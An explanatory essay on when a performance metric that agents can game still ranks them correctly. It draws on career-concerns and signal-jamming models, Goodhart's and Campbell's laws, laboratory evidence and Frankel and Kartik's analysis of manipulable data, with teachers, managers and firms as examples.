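# When a Performance Metric That Can Be Gamed Still Helps to Choose Between Agents

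## What a score must do to help choose between agents

A performance metric is a number used to indicate how well an agent, such as a worker, a school, a firm or an AI model, does its job. Agents, or the people responsible for them, can often game the metric, which means raising it without doing the job any better. An evaluator who uses such a metric to choose between agents needs to know whether the better agent still tends to score higher when any of them may have gamed it.

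Suppose a head teacher has one permanent post to fill and two candidates, Adams and Brown, who have each taught a class for a year. She wants to keep the one whose pupils learn more. She cannot observe that directly, but she has each class's average result on a standard test. A simple model splits this score into three parts:

s = q + g + e

The head teacher sees only the score, s, which is the sum of quality, gaming gain and noise. Quality, q, is the result that the teaching alone would produce on average. The gaming gain, g, is what the teacher adds by means that don't increase what the pupils know, such as drilling them on last year's questions or on the tricks of one question format. Noise, e, is everything else that moves the result, such as a week of flu or a lucky choice of questions. It averages zero over many classes and is unrelated to quality.

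Gaming can raise scores a lot. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes an investigation in Atlanta that found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Most gaming is milder and legal. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) reports that, in many studies of American school accountability, scores on a test rise once it carries consequences for teachers, while scores on other tests of the same subject rise much more slowly or not at all. Neal grants that this doesn't prove gaming, since two tests never cover quite the same content, but he finds many of the results hard to explain without it.

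### Estimating, ranking and motivating

An evaluator can use a score to estimate an agent's level (how good is Adams?), to rank or select agents (is Adams better than Brown?), or to motivate them (will Adams teach better because the score counts?). Gaming can make a score useless for one of these purposes without affecting another.

Let Adams have a quality of 60 and Brown 50, and leave noise aside. Both coach their classes, and both gain 20 points. The scores are 80 and 70. As estimates of level these are useless, 20 points too high in each case, and a head teacher who demanded a true standard of 65 would wrongly pass them both. As a ranking they are perfect: Adams leads by ten points, exactly as she should. Now let Brown coach harder and gain 35 while Adams still gains 20. Brown wins by 85 to 80, and the head teacher keeps the wrong person. In general Adams scores higher whenever

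(q_A − q_B) + (g_A − g_B) + (e_A − e_B) > 0,

so whatever gaming gain the two have in common drops out of the comparison.

The Uniform CPA exam, which American accountants take, is a real case of gaming distorting the level of scores. Neal reports that the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40 percent in 2005 to over 50 percent in 2010, while content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the accountants' institute changed the section's computer format without significantly changing its content, and the pass rate dropped by more than 10 percent that year. Tens of thousands of people sit the exam each quarter, so chance cannot explain swings of this size, and college teaching does not improve and then worsen so quickly. Neal's explanation is that test-preparation companies had refined their tricks for the old format and had to start again with the new one. Anyone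 who used the pass rate to measure how much accounting the candidates knew would have been badly misled.

Neal still thinks the institute probably certifies the candidates who know accounting best, provided that nearly all candidates take the coaching. He makes a similar case for the Graduate Record Exam, which American graduate schools use to compare applicants. Preparation courses for it build few lasting skills, but the scores can still rank applicants reliably if students with more aptitude find test-taking tricks no harder to learn than others do. Both arguments rest on assumptions about who games the test and how well, and Neal offers no data on either. A fixed pass mark also weakens the argument for the accountants' exam, because selection then depends on the level of the scores, and coaching will lift some weaker candidates above the mark even if it doesn't change how candidates rank.

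Estimating levels also requires more of the test than ranking does. To find out whether this year's ten-year-olds know more mathematics than last year's, a test maker has to reuse some questions or try them out on other pupils first. Otherwise a higher average could mean only that the test was easier. But teachers coach pupils with old questions, and according to Neal a modern test often contains twenty percent or more of the previous year's questions. A test made entirely of new questions can still rank everyone who takes it that day, even though its scores can't be compared with the previous year's.

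When a score is also used to motivate agents, gaming it does harm even if the ranking comes out right. Suppose the coaching that gave Adams and Brown their 20 points each took forty hours of lessons. The head teacher still picks the right candidate, but each class has lost forty hours of teaching. An applicant to graduate school prepares for the test once, whereas teachers who coach take lesson time from every class, every year. If the score was meant to make them teach better, it has had the opposite effect. This mismatch between the actions that raise a score and the actions that create value is called distortion.

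### Two measures of informativeness

A ranking of two particular teachers is either right or wrong. To judge a score as a tool for choosing, an evaluator has to know how it performs across the whole pool of agents, and how far it improves her estimates or her choices is its informativeness. The standard statistical measure is R squared, the share of the variance in quality that the score accounts for. If r is the correlation between score and quality across agents, and the evaluator predicts quality from the score with a straight line, R squared is simply r². When nobody games,

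R² = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)),

so a score whose noise has the same spread as quality has an R squared of one half and a correlation of about 0.71.

R squared suits an evaluator who wants estimates. One who has to choose may prefer pairwise accuracy, the probability that the better of two randomly drawn agents has the higher score. A coin toss achieves 50%. If score and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of the two), pairwise accuracy depends on r alone:

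pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from the differences in quality and score between two randomly drawn agents. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is again r. The score ranks the pair correctly when the differences have the same sign. After rescaling to unit variance, the quality difference is u and the score difference is r·u + √(1 − r²)·v, where u and v are independent standard normal variables. The point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The quality difference changes sign across one line through the origin and the score difference across another, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The signs therefore disagree with probability arccos(r)/π, so the score ranks the pair correctly with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

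| Correlation r | R squared | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.87 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Dunlap made this kind of conversion from a correlation to a probability in 1994, as Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) recount. They also cite evidence that people find such probabilities easier to understand, and more useful, than the traditional statistics. The table helps show why. A score that leaves three quarters of the variance in quality unexplained still picks the better of two agents two times in three, though its R squared makes it sound almost worthless. Even a score with an R squared of 0.75 picks the wrong agent in one pair out of six.

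R squared and pairwise accuracy stay the same if every agent's score rises by the same amount, so neither can be used to detect that kind of drift. Unlike R squared, pairwise accuracy depends on the direction of the correlation. Correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 have the same R squared, but a correlation of −0.5 gives a pairwise accuracy of 33%, worse than a coin flip, so R squared alone cannot distinguish a helpful score from a misleading one.

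The formula averages over all possible pairs of agents. Two finalists for a teaching post may well be closer in quality than two teachers drawn at random, and if they are, the score will pick the better one less often than the table suggests. The formula also assumes normal distributions. If a few agents cheat heavily while the rest are honest, the scores no longer follow a bell curve, and the formula is only a rough guide.

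### Signals for a contract and signals for a choice

A well-known result in economics about informative signals doesn't answer the head teacher's problem, though it is easy to mistake for an answer. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who pays an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal sees an outcome x, which depends on the agent's effort a and on luck. Holmstrom asked whether pay should also depend on a further signal y that the principal can observe.

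His answer is the informativeness principle: y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what x already carries. Formally, y is worthless when the joint probability of the two signals splits up as

p(x, y | a) = p(x | a) · p(y | x).

Effort does not appear in the last factor, so a principal who knows x can learn nothing more about effort from y. In every other case, if y costs nothing to collect, some contract that uses it makes both parties strictly better off, however noisy y is. In the textbook example of insurance, a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss. Once the insurer knows that a burglary happened, the size of the loss provides no further evidence about precautions, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

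Holmstrom's proof uses the first-order approach, a shortcut that checks only that the agent cannot gain by slightly changing their effort. The principle can fail when this shortcut does, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* proves that, for almost all parameter values, a signal that is informative in a suitably global sense has positive value.

The principle concerns what the agent did, but the head teacher wants to know how good the agent is. In the basic model, the principal has no choice of agents to make and nothing to find out, because she knows the agent's preferences and can work out in advance how much effort her contract will produce. The best contract still pays as if she were drawing inferences from the outcome, which Holmström calls "quite surprising".

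A signal can therefore be worth including in a contract even if it is useless for selection. For example, if pay depends on a log of lessons held, teachers who might have skipped lessons will turn up. But Adams and Brown will then have identical logs, which can't help the head teacher decide which of them to keep.

A signal can even count in opposite directions. Suppose that test results depend on talent as well as effort, and that the head teacher has the candidates' old university grades. For the choice between them, high grades are a point in favour. In a contract meant to reward effort, they should lower the credit for any given result, because a talented teacher needs less effort to reach it. (Firms follow the same logic when they judge a manager against competitors in the same market: if everyone had a good year, a good year is weak evidence of hard work.)

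A signal that is better for selecting agents does not always motivate them better. In models of career concerns, agents work hard so that others will think them talented. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) notes in its survey of earlier work that a more informative signal does not necessarily strengthen incentives in these models.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

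Discussions of gaming usually begin with the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People call it Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, but the wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

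The slogan claims more than that. Goodhart was writing about a regularity, a relation between two quantities that held before anyone put pressure on it. In the example of the teachers, the regularity might be that classes scoring 80 have teachers of quality 80. Once both teachers coach, it collapses, because a score of 80 now means a quality of 60. Yet the score still ranks the two teachers correctly, so it has not ceased to be a good measure for choosing between them. Goodhart's sentence does not settle whether the ranking survives when the regularity collapses. Strathern did have ranking in mind. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which discriminates less between students the more everyone expects to get one.

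The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* objects more bluntly that the slogan "can't be right". Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. A health service can also set a target for smallpox cases without spoiling the count. The post concludes that only proxies suffer from Goodhart's law, but it goes too far in claiming that direct measures of an output cannot be gamed. Few scores are so direct that g has to be zero. Even the smallpox count includes only the cases that someone detects, so officials could lower it by testing less, as a reader pointed out beneath the post.

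The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law by studying social programmes, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Unlike in the slogan, in this law corruption is a matter of degree, and it harms both the indicator and the work being measured. Both harms occurred in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores, and turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell took his evidence seriously but described it as "predominantly anecdotal", and it includes no check of whether the corrupted indicators still ranked the better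 performers higher.

Later writers stretched Goodhart's law over so many kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set out to separate them. They speak of a goal and a metric, which correspond to quality and score, and of a regulator, who corresponds to the evaluator. Their four types are:

- Regressional. Whoever selects for a high score also selects for luck, so the agents chosen are on average less good than their scores suggest.
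- Extremal. At extreme scores the relation between score and quality may differ from the one that held in the ordinary range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal. The evaluator's own intervention breaks the link. A planner who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills will slow the wind by building them.
- Adversarial. Agents with goals of their own act on the score, or on whatever connects it to quality.

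Gaming in the ordinary sense is the adversarial type, but Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the types often occur together and that an agent can do damage by making any of the others worse. Only the regressional type is unavoidable. It arises with any inexact measure, even when the agents are honest, and is most severe when the evaluator picks from the very top of the list.

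## When every agent games by the same amount

Coaching gave Adams and Brown 20 points each, so the gains cancelled and the ranking was still correct. That example assumed the gains were equal without explaining why. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) showed how equal gains can arise among self-interested agents. The paper, which first appeared in 1982, presents the standard model of career concerns.

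### The career-concerns model

In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output each year is the sum of her talent, her effort and noise. Nobody, including the manager, knows her talent, and employers see only her output, not her effort. Competition among employers pushes her pay up to the output they expect from her. They pay in advance, so working harder this year cannot raise this year's pay, but it can raise her pay in later years by making her look more talented.

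Talent here corresponds to quality, and effort to the gaming gain. The analogy is imperfect, because employers value what the manager's effort produces, whereas coaching teaches pupils little. But effort and coaching cause the same problem for anyone inferring talent from output, since both raise the score without raising the quality behind it.

The simplest version of the model, which Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out, covers two years. Suppose that many schools compete for Adams and Brown, and that each teacher's pay next year will equal the quality the schools expect of her, measured in test points. Before the test the schools know nothing that distinguishes the two. They believe that quality is normally distributed with mean m, that noise is normal too, and that each teacher will add g* points by gaming. After the test they subtract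 g* from the score. Because what remains still contains noise, they move their estimate only part of the way from m towards it:

estimate = m + k(s − g* − m), where k = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

The weight k is the same fraction as the R squared of a score that nobody games.

Now take the teacher's side. If she adds g points while the schools expect g*, she can expect an estimate of m + k(g − g*), so each extra point of gaming raises next year's pay by k. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one point of pay next year, and let C(g) be the cost of gaming, which rises ever more steeply. She chooses g to maximise

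δ[m + k(g − g*)] − C(g),

and therefore games until one more point costs as much as it brings in:

C′(g) = δk.

This condition does not depend on the schools' expectation g*, so her best choice is the same whatever they expect. Schools that understand her position can work out that choice, and in equilibrium they expect exactly what she does. The condition does not depend on her own quality either, so Adams and Brown, who face the same costs and rewards, game by the same amount.

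To reproduce the earlier example, let quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 10, so that k is one half. Let δ be 0.8, the cost of gaming g²/100 and the average quality 55. The condition becomes g/50 = 0.4, which gives a gaming gain of 20. With no noise, Adams scores 80. The schools subtract 20 to get 60, then take the midpoint between 60 and the average of 55, which gives an estimate of 57.5. The same steps give 52.5 for Brown. Honest scores of 60 and 50 would have led to the same estimates. R squared is still one half and pairwise accuracy is still 75%. Each teacher has borne a gaming cost of 4 points without deceiving anyone.

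Economists call this signal jamming. The formula implies that a less noisy test leads to more of it. If the test makers removed all the noise, k would rise to 1 and the gaming gain to 40, because schools that trust a score more also reward it more.

### Why the agents cannot stop

Suppose Adams decides not to coach. Her score falls to 60, but the schools still subtract 20 because they cannot see that she didn't coach. They estimate her quality at 47.5 instead of 57.5. She loses ten points of pay next year, worth 8 today, and saves only the 4 that coaching would have cost her. Holmstrom writes that "the manager cannot fool the market" but remains trapped, as in a rat race, because anyone who does less than employers expect looks less able than she is.

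The schools could not solve the problem by trusting the teachers. If they believed that nobody coached and therefore subtracted nothing, a teacher who coached by 20 points would gain 8 at a cost of 4, and the schools would soon have reason to stop believing it. Both teachers would be better off if nobody coached, since the estimates would be the same and the cost would disappear, but neither teacher can bring this about alone.

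Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the same reasoning to company earnings. He showed that managers who care about the share price inflate current earnings even though investors see through the inflation. Many economists had argued that these managers would have no reason to inflate earnings in an efficient stock market, because investors would not be fooled.

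In his model, a firm's natural earnings have a lasting part and a passing part, and investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, which lowers next year's by more than they gain now. For example, they can neglect client service or charge prices that drive customers away later. Investors cannot observe the borrowing, but they can work out how much to expect. If a firm brings forward $10 million every year and gives up $12 million the year after each time, it reports $2 million less than its natural earnings from the second year on. Investors who understand this add the $2 million back. They value the firm correctly, but the borrowing makes it worth less.

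How far managers go depends on the fraction π of their shares that they expect to sell at the current price, on the weight α that investors put on current earnings, and on the discount rate r. They borrow until the last dollar costs them

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars of next year's earnings. With r at 10%, π at one tenth and α at one half, that comes to $1.83, whereas a manager who planned to sell nothing would refuse to give up more than $1.10. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

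He also warned that researchers would struggle to find such behaviour in company accounts. Spending on a new factory is easy to see there, so managers gain little by cutting it, and they instead cut investments that accounts record badly. Signal jamming is therefore easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows each participant's true ability and exactly what each has seen.

### A laboratory test

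Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, ran such a test with 84 students in Bonn and London. Each group of seven had three managers and four firms and played twelve rounds. In each round the computer drew an ability from 0 to 19 for each manager, who did not learn it. The manager chose an effort from 0 to 19, at a cost that rose ever more steeply, and her score was the sum of ability and effort, without noise. The firms then bid for her. The firm that hired her earned her ability minus her wage, so her effort was worth nothing to it, which makes the experiment closer to gaming than Holmstrom's own model is.

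Firms in half of the groups saw only the scores, while firms in the other half also saw each manager's ability. Effort was pointless in the second case, so the theory predicts none. Managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when firms could see it (p = 0.01 for the difference).

The direction of the difference supports the theory, but the amounts of effort are weaker evidence. Because abilities in the experiment have a lowest and a highest value, the theory allows any effort from 0 to 12 when ability is hidden, as long as all managers choose the same amount. A stricter assumption about how firms interpret unexpectedly low or high scores narrows the prediction to 12, but the managers chose far less, and the firms' stated beliefs did not fit that assumption. When ability was not hidden, effort averaged 4.17, although the theory predicts zero. Koch and colleagues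 attribute this to mistakes, which can only raise effort when the right answer is zero, and average effort in these groups fell to around 3 as the managers gained experience. If the managers with hidden ability were equally prone to such mistakes, signal jamming accounts for less than three of their seven points of effort.

The evidence on beliefs is more favourable. After the eighth round of the hidden-ability sessions, the firms stated the ability they would expect at each possible score. On average, their answers did not differ significantly from the true abilities, and the managers predicted the firms' answers closely. When firms saw only the score, an extra point of ability raised their wage offers by 0.38 and an extra point of effort raised them by 0.43. These two effects did not differ significantly, as expected if firms cannot tell ability from effort. When firms could see ability,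 effort had almost no effect on wages.

Individual firms still made expensive errors. In the hidden-ability groups, 77% of the wage offers that managers accepted in the first six rounds lost the firm money, compared with 36% in the last six. A manager takes the highest bid, which tends to come from the firm that overrates her most. So the claim that gaming deceives nobody held for the average firm, but it held only roughly for the winning bidder, and only after practice.

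The managers also gamed by different amounts, which matters more for ranking, even though they all had the same costs and information. If those in a group had all chosen the same effort, the scores would have ranked them perfectly. But effort had a standard deviation of 4.89, not far below the 5.77 for ability, and half the firms said afterwards that managers had chosen very different levels. Because managers didn't know their own ability, they couldn't match their effort to it, so the two were unrelated. If all of the spread in effort arose within groups, it would reduce the score's R squared from 1 to about 0.58.

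An earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka found the opposite effect. Managers worked harder when firms could see ability and effort separately (5.50) than when they could not (3.56). In that experiment, effort earned the firm money, and firms set a wage both before and after the manager chose her effort. Koch and colleagues argue that the managers were repaying generous wages and wanted firms to notice. If this plausible explanation is right, the wish to repay a wage can easily outweigh signal jamming where effort benefits the evaluator, but coaching for a test doesn't benefit the evaluator in this way.

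### Where equal gaming does damage

An evaluator must know the gaming gain to subtract it. In the model, the schools calculate g* from the teachers' costs and rewards, which few real evaluators could do. When there are many agents, the average score exceeds average quality by g*, so an evaluator who knows average quality from another source can subtract it from the average score to find g*. Schools that only want to rank Adams and Brown don't need to know g*. The scores could mislead them only if they compared one of them with a candidate whose score included a different gaming gain.

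Such candidates are common because stakes differ. Holmstrom's manager works hardest at the start of her career, when employers know little about her and a single year's output can change their minds. In the numerical example, suppose quality stays fixed and a teacher looks only one year ahead. Schools then put a weight of 1/2 on her first score, 1/3 on her second and 1/10 on her ninth, and her gain from gaming shrinks in proportion, from 20 points in the first year to 4 in the ninth. A ninth-year teacher of quality 60 then scores 64, and a newcomer of quality 50 scores 70. Raw scores put them in the wrong order, so an evaluator has to subtract 4 from the ninth-year teacher's score and 20 from the newcomer's to rank them correctly.

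Teachers who look further ahead will game more at every stage of their careers, because part of a good impression carries over from each year to the next, but their gaming will still decline over time. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected errors in Holmstrom's formulas for effort over many years and reports that the results remain qualitatively the same. There is less evidence from real careers. Holmstrom cites a study by Medoff and Abraham suggesting that younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same jobs, though he concedes that the evidence was not overwhelmingly strong.

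Stakes can also differ between groups of agents. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. If the Americans inflate earnings more as a result, an investor who applies the same correction to both countries will misjudge companies in at least one of them.

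A ceiling on the score does a different kind of harm, which no correction can undo. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and two teachers of quality 70 and 85 each gain 30 points from gaming. Both score 100, though the second would have scored 115 without the ceiling. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, even knowing that both gained 30. With the numbers used so far (an average quality of 55, and standard deviations of 10 for both quality and noise), a common gain of 30 puts about one teacher in seven at the ceiling. A gain of 45 puts half of them there, so in one pair out of four both teachers have the top score. The ties are mostly among the better teachers, whom an evaluator most wants to distinguish.

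A pass mark can have the same effect from below. Dewatripont and colleagues describe students whose talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and who can add one point to their grade by working. Working costs them between one third and two thirds of a point of future pay. If employers see the full grade, students don't work, because the extra point helps only those with no talent, and no student knows whether she is one of them. Their grades then match their talent exactly. If employers see only whether the grade reached 1, every student works, because failing would show that she has no talent. Dewatripont and colleagues use the example to show that employers can get more effort out of students by learning less about them. But because everybody passes, the result doesn't help an evaluator choose between the students, even though each of them added exactly one point.

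The last premise is that effort adds to talent. If it multiplies talent, as when extra hours of work achieve more in the hands of an abler person, equal effort no longer brings equal gains. Let g now stand for effort and let the score be gq + e. When everyone makes the same effort,

R² = g²Var(q) / (g²Var(q) + Var(e)).

If quality and noise have equal variance, R squared is 0.2 at an effort of one half, 0.5 at an effort of 1 and 0.8 at an effort of 2. When everyone works harder, differences in quality affect the score more while the noise stays the same, so the score becomes more informative. But effort may not stay equal across agents. In Holmstrom's multiplicative example, managers whom employers already consider able work too hard, and those considered less able work too little.

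Dewatripont and colleagues add that the model has a single equilibrium only because it is additive, and that several can exist when effort and talent reinforce each other. For example, suppose quality has a mean of 2, quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, effort g has a disutility of g²/2, and there is no discounting. If employers expect effort g*, each extra point of score raises their estimate by g*/(g*² + 1), and each extra unit of effort adds 2 points to the score on average. In equilibrium the benefit of effort, 2g*/(g*² + 1), must equal its marginal disutility, g*, which is true at both g* = 0 and g* = 1. At g* = 0, nobody tries, so the scores are pure noise and employers ignore them, which leaves agents no reason to try. At g* = 1, the same agents take the same test and produce scores with an R squared of one half.

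## When agents differ in how well they game

In the career-concerns model, Adams and Brown gain equally from coaching because it takes the same effort and brings the same rewards for both. Some real teachers are better than others at guessing next year's questions, and some have scruples about coaching. When gaming ability varies, the head teacher's chance of keeping the better candidate depends on how much the score matters to the candidates.

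Let w stand for the stakes, meaning what one extra point of score is worth to a teacher, and suppose that adding g points by gaming costs g²/(2mγ). The number m describes how manipulable the test is for everyone, and γ is the individual teacher's gaming ability. She games until the next point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when g/(mγ) = w. Her gaming gain is therefore

g = w · m · γ.

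The earlier cost of g²/100 corresponds to mγ = 50. Adams still has that cost, so she gains 20 points from gaming at stakes of 0.4. Suppose Brown is better at gaming, with mγ = 87.5, and gains 35. With their qualities still at 60 and 50, Brown wins by 85 to 80, as in the opening example. At half the stakes, the gains shrink to 10 and 17.5, and Adams wins by 70 to 67.5. Brown wins only when the stakes are above about 0.27.

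When teachers gain different amounts from gaming, the head teacher can no longer correct the ranking by subtraction, because she sees only each teacher's total score. A score of 85 could come from a teacher of quality 65 who gained 20 points or from one of quality 50 who gained 35. If she subtracts the average gain from everyone, her estimates are right on average, but the order of the teachers doesn't change.

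### Biased supervisors and biased earnings reports

An early version of this idea concerned bosses who play favourites. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, modelled a firm that relies on a supervisor's rating to set a worker's pay and to decide whether to move the worker to another job. The supervisor likes some workers and dislikes others, and the firm doesn't know which. It compares the rating with its own rough information and fines the supervisor for discrepancies. The supervisor then shades the rating by

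bias = (liking for the worker × effect of the rating on pay) / price of bias,

where the price reflects how steeply the fine rises.

Supervisors' likes and dislikes cancel out in this model, so ratings are correct on average and show no inflation. They are still a poorer guide to talent than honest ratings would be, and they get worse as more pay depends on them. If the effect of ratings on pay doubles, every bias doubles and the variance of bias quadruples. Prendergast and Topel stress that the firm's own pay scheme creates this bias, unlike ordinary measurement noise. They prove that more favouritism leads to worse job assignments, and they cite a study of Navy supervisors who distorted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

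Fischer and Verrecchia's model of 2000 applies the same reasoning to company earnings. As Nguyen (2015) explains in *Reporting Bias*, a manager sees the firm's true earnings and reports them with a bias b, which costs her cb²/2. She gains x for each dollar on the share price. Investors don't know x, which can even be negative if she wants the price to fall. If the price rises by β for each dollar of reported earnings, her best bias is (β/c)x, and investors who allow for this set

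β = Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(n) + (β/c)²Var(x)),

where v is the firm's value and n is the error in even the true earnings. The slope β is also the R squared of the report. When investors know x, the last term vanishes and β is the share of variance that an honest report would explain, as in Stein's model. When they don't know x, they can subtract only the average bias, and the rest acts as noise.

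The average amount of gaming can therefore be a bad guide to the damage. Suppose Var(v), Var(x), c and the average of x are all 1, and Var(n) is 0. Then β is 0.68, the average bias is 0.68, and the report explains 68% of the variance in value. If investors then learn each manager's x, they trust the report fully, and both β and the average bias rise to 1. Managers inflate earnings by nearly 50% more than before, but the report is now perfectly informative. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) makes the same distinction. When investors know more about the firm, they rely less on the report and managers bias it less. When investors know more about managers' incentives, the price reacts more strongly to the report and managers bias it more.

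A change in American disclosure rules provides some evidence for the model. New rules in 2006 forced firms to reveal more about executives' pay, and firms adopted them at different times. Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, found that share prices of firms under the new rules came to respond more strongly to earnings reports, relative to those of other firms, as the model predicts. Profitable firms accounted for most of the increase. Greater disclosure may not be the only cause, since firms that had to publish executives' pay may also have changed it, and with it the incentive to inflate earnings.

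### The correlation between score and quality

Both of these models assume that the motive to distort is unrelated to quality. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a more general theory. Each agent has a natural action, which is what the agent would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily the agent can go beyond that action. In the terms used here, the natural action is the score without gaming, which equals quality when there is no noise. The main result is that when the stakes are higher or the score is easier to manipulate, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

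A later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2021), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, contains a linear version in which the gaming gain is the product w · m · γ, as for Adams and Brown. From this version one can work out exactly how much information is lost. Leave noise aside, so that s = q + g. Write σ_q and σ_g for the standard deviations of quality and of gaming gains, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between quality and gaming ability across agents. Because all agents face the same w and m, ρ is also the correlation between quality and gaming gains. Then

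Cov(s, q) = σ_q² + ρσ_qσ_g

Var(s) = σ_q² + σ_g² + 2ρσ_qσ_g.

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Dividing through by σ_q² and writing G for the gaming ratio σ_g/σ_q gives

r = (1 + ρG) / √(1 + G² + 2ρG).

The gaming ratio itself is

G = stakes × manipulability × (spread of gaming ability) / (spread of quality).

Average gaming ability doesn't appear in the formula. If all agents are equally good at gaming the metric, G is zero and r is 1, however high the stakes are. In the laboratory experiment by Koch and colleagues, G was at most about 0.85.

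The spread of quality matters as much as the spread of gaming ability. Suppose the head teacher uses interviews to draw up a shortlist, and its members differ half as much in quality as the whole pool but just as much in gaming ability. G then doubles, even though nobody games more than before.

The next table converts r into pairwise accuracy with the arcsine formula. The figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that quality and gaming ability are jointly normal and that there is no noise. The last column shows the limit as G grows without bound.

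| Quality-gaming correlation | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = +0.5 | 83% | 77% | 73% | 67% |
| ρ = 0 | 75% | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| ρ = −0.5 | 67% | 50% | 41% | 33% |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row. The derivative of r with respect to G is −G(1 − ρ²) divided by a positive number, so without noise a larger gaming ratio always lowers the correlation, whatever the sign of ρ. As G grows, r approaches ρ. Differences in score then come almost entirely from gaming ability, so the score tracks quality only as well as gaming ability does.

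With ρ = 0, the score becomes less informative about quality as G rises, but a higher score still indicates higher quality on average. Even at G = 4, where gaming gains vary four times as much as quality, the better agent gets the higher score 58% of the time. The score also becomes a better measure of gaming ability, which accounts for half of its variance at G = 1 and 94% at G = 4. Higher stakes therefore help an evaluator who cares about that ability. Frankel and Kartik point out that a college might be such an evaluator, if students who are good at studying for a test are also good at studying for the college's courses.

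When ρ is positive, the score's accuracy has a minimum that holds at any level of stakes. For example, if ρ is 0.5, the score ranks at least two-thirds of pairs correctly.

When ρ is negative, the score can rank agents backwards. Across the pool, each extra point of quality changes the gaming gain by ρG points on average, so the score changes by 1 + ρG. At ρ = −0.5 and G = 2, an agent who is one point better gains one point less from gaming, and the score carries no information about which of two agents is better. The same is true whenever G = −1/ρ, and when G is larger than that, the worse agent tends to score higher. With a mild negative correlation of ρ = −0.1, gaming gains would have to vary ten times as much as quality to reach this threshold.

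Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note the same reversal. When ρ is negative and the score carries enough weight, a higher score indicates lower quality. An evaluator who knew this could pick the lower scorer and be right 59% of the time at ρ = −0.5 and G = 4. But this works only while the agents don't know about it, because they will start to game their scores downwards once low scores bring rewards.

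### Is the better agent also the better gamer?

Frankel and Kartik expect ρ to be positive in college admissions, because richer families can provide both better schooling and more help with the test. They find a negative ρ plausible on a shopping platform, where a product's observed rating can include fake reviews, because a seller unscrupulous enough to buy reviews may also cut corners on the product. They don't suggest a sign for web search, where gaming ability is a site owner's skill at search engine optimisation, interest in it, or money to spend on it. There, ρ could be positive, because a well-funded site can pay for both good articles and good optimisation, or negative, because a site with nothing useful to offer may have no other way of attracting visitors.

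These signs are guesses based on plausibility rather than measurement. ρ is hard to measure because an evaluator who needs the score because she can't observe quality also can't directly observe quality's correlation with anything. She has to guess from what makes an agent good at gaming. If it is intelligence, money or diligence, these probably raise quality too, which would make ρ positive. If it is dishonesty, or having no better way to succeed, ρ may well be negative.

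The formula also makes Neal's argument about the Graduate Record Exam more precise. His condition, that abler students find test-taking tricks no harder to learn than others do, means in this model that ρ is not negative. That is enough for the exam to pick the abler of two applicants more than half the time, but G also has to be small for the ranking to be reliable. If coaching gains were unrelated to aptitude and varied twice as much as aptitude does, the exam would pick the abler applicant only 65% of the time.

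A positive ρ makes the score more accurate across the pool without making it fair to each agent. If two students have the same aptitude, the one whose parents paid for coaching still scores higher.

### How new observers make a score less useful

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing an agent's score to more observers can make it less informative to those who could already see it. The new observers give the agent more to gain from scoring well, which raises G for everyone who uses the score.

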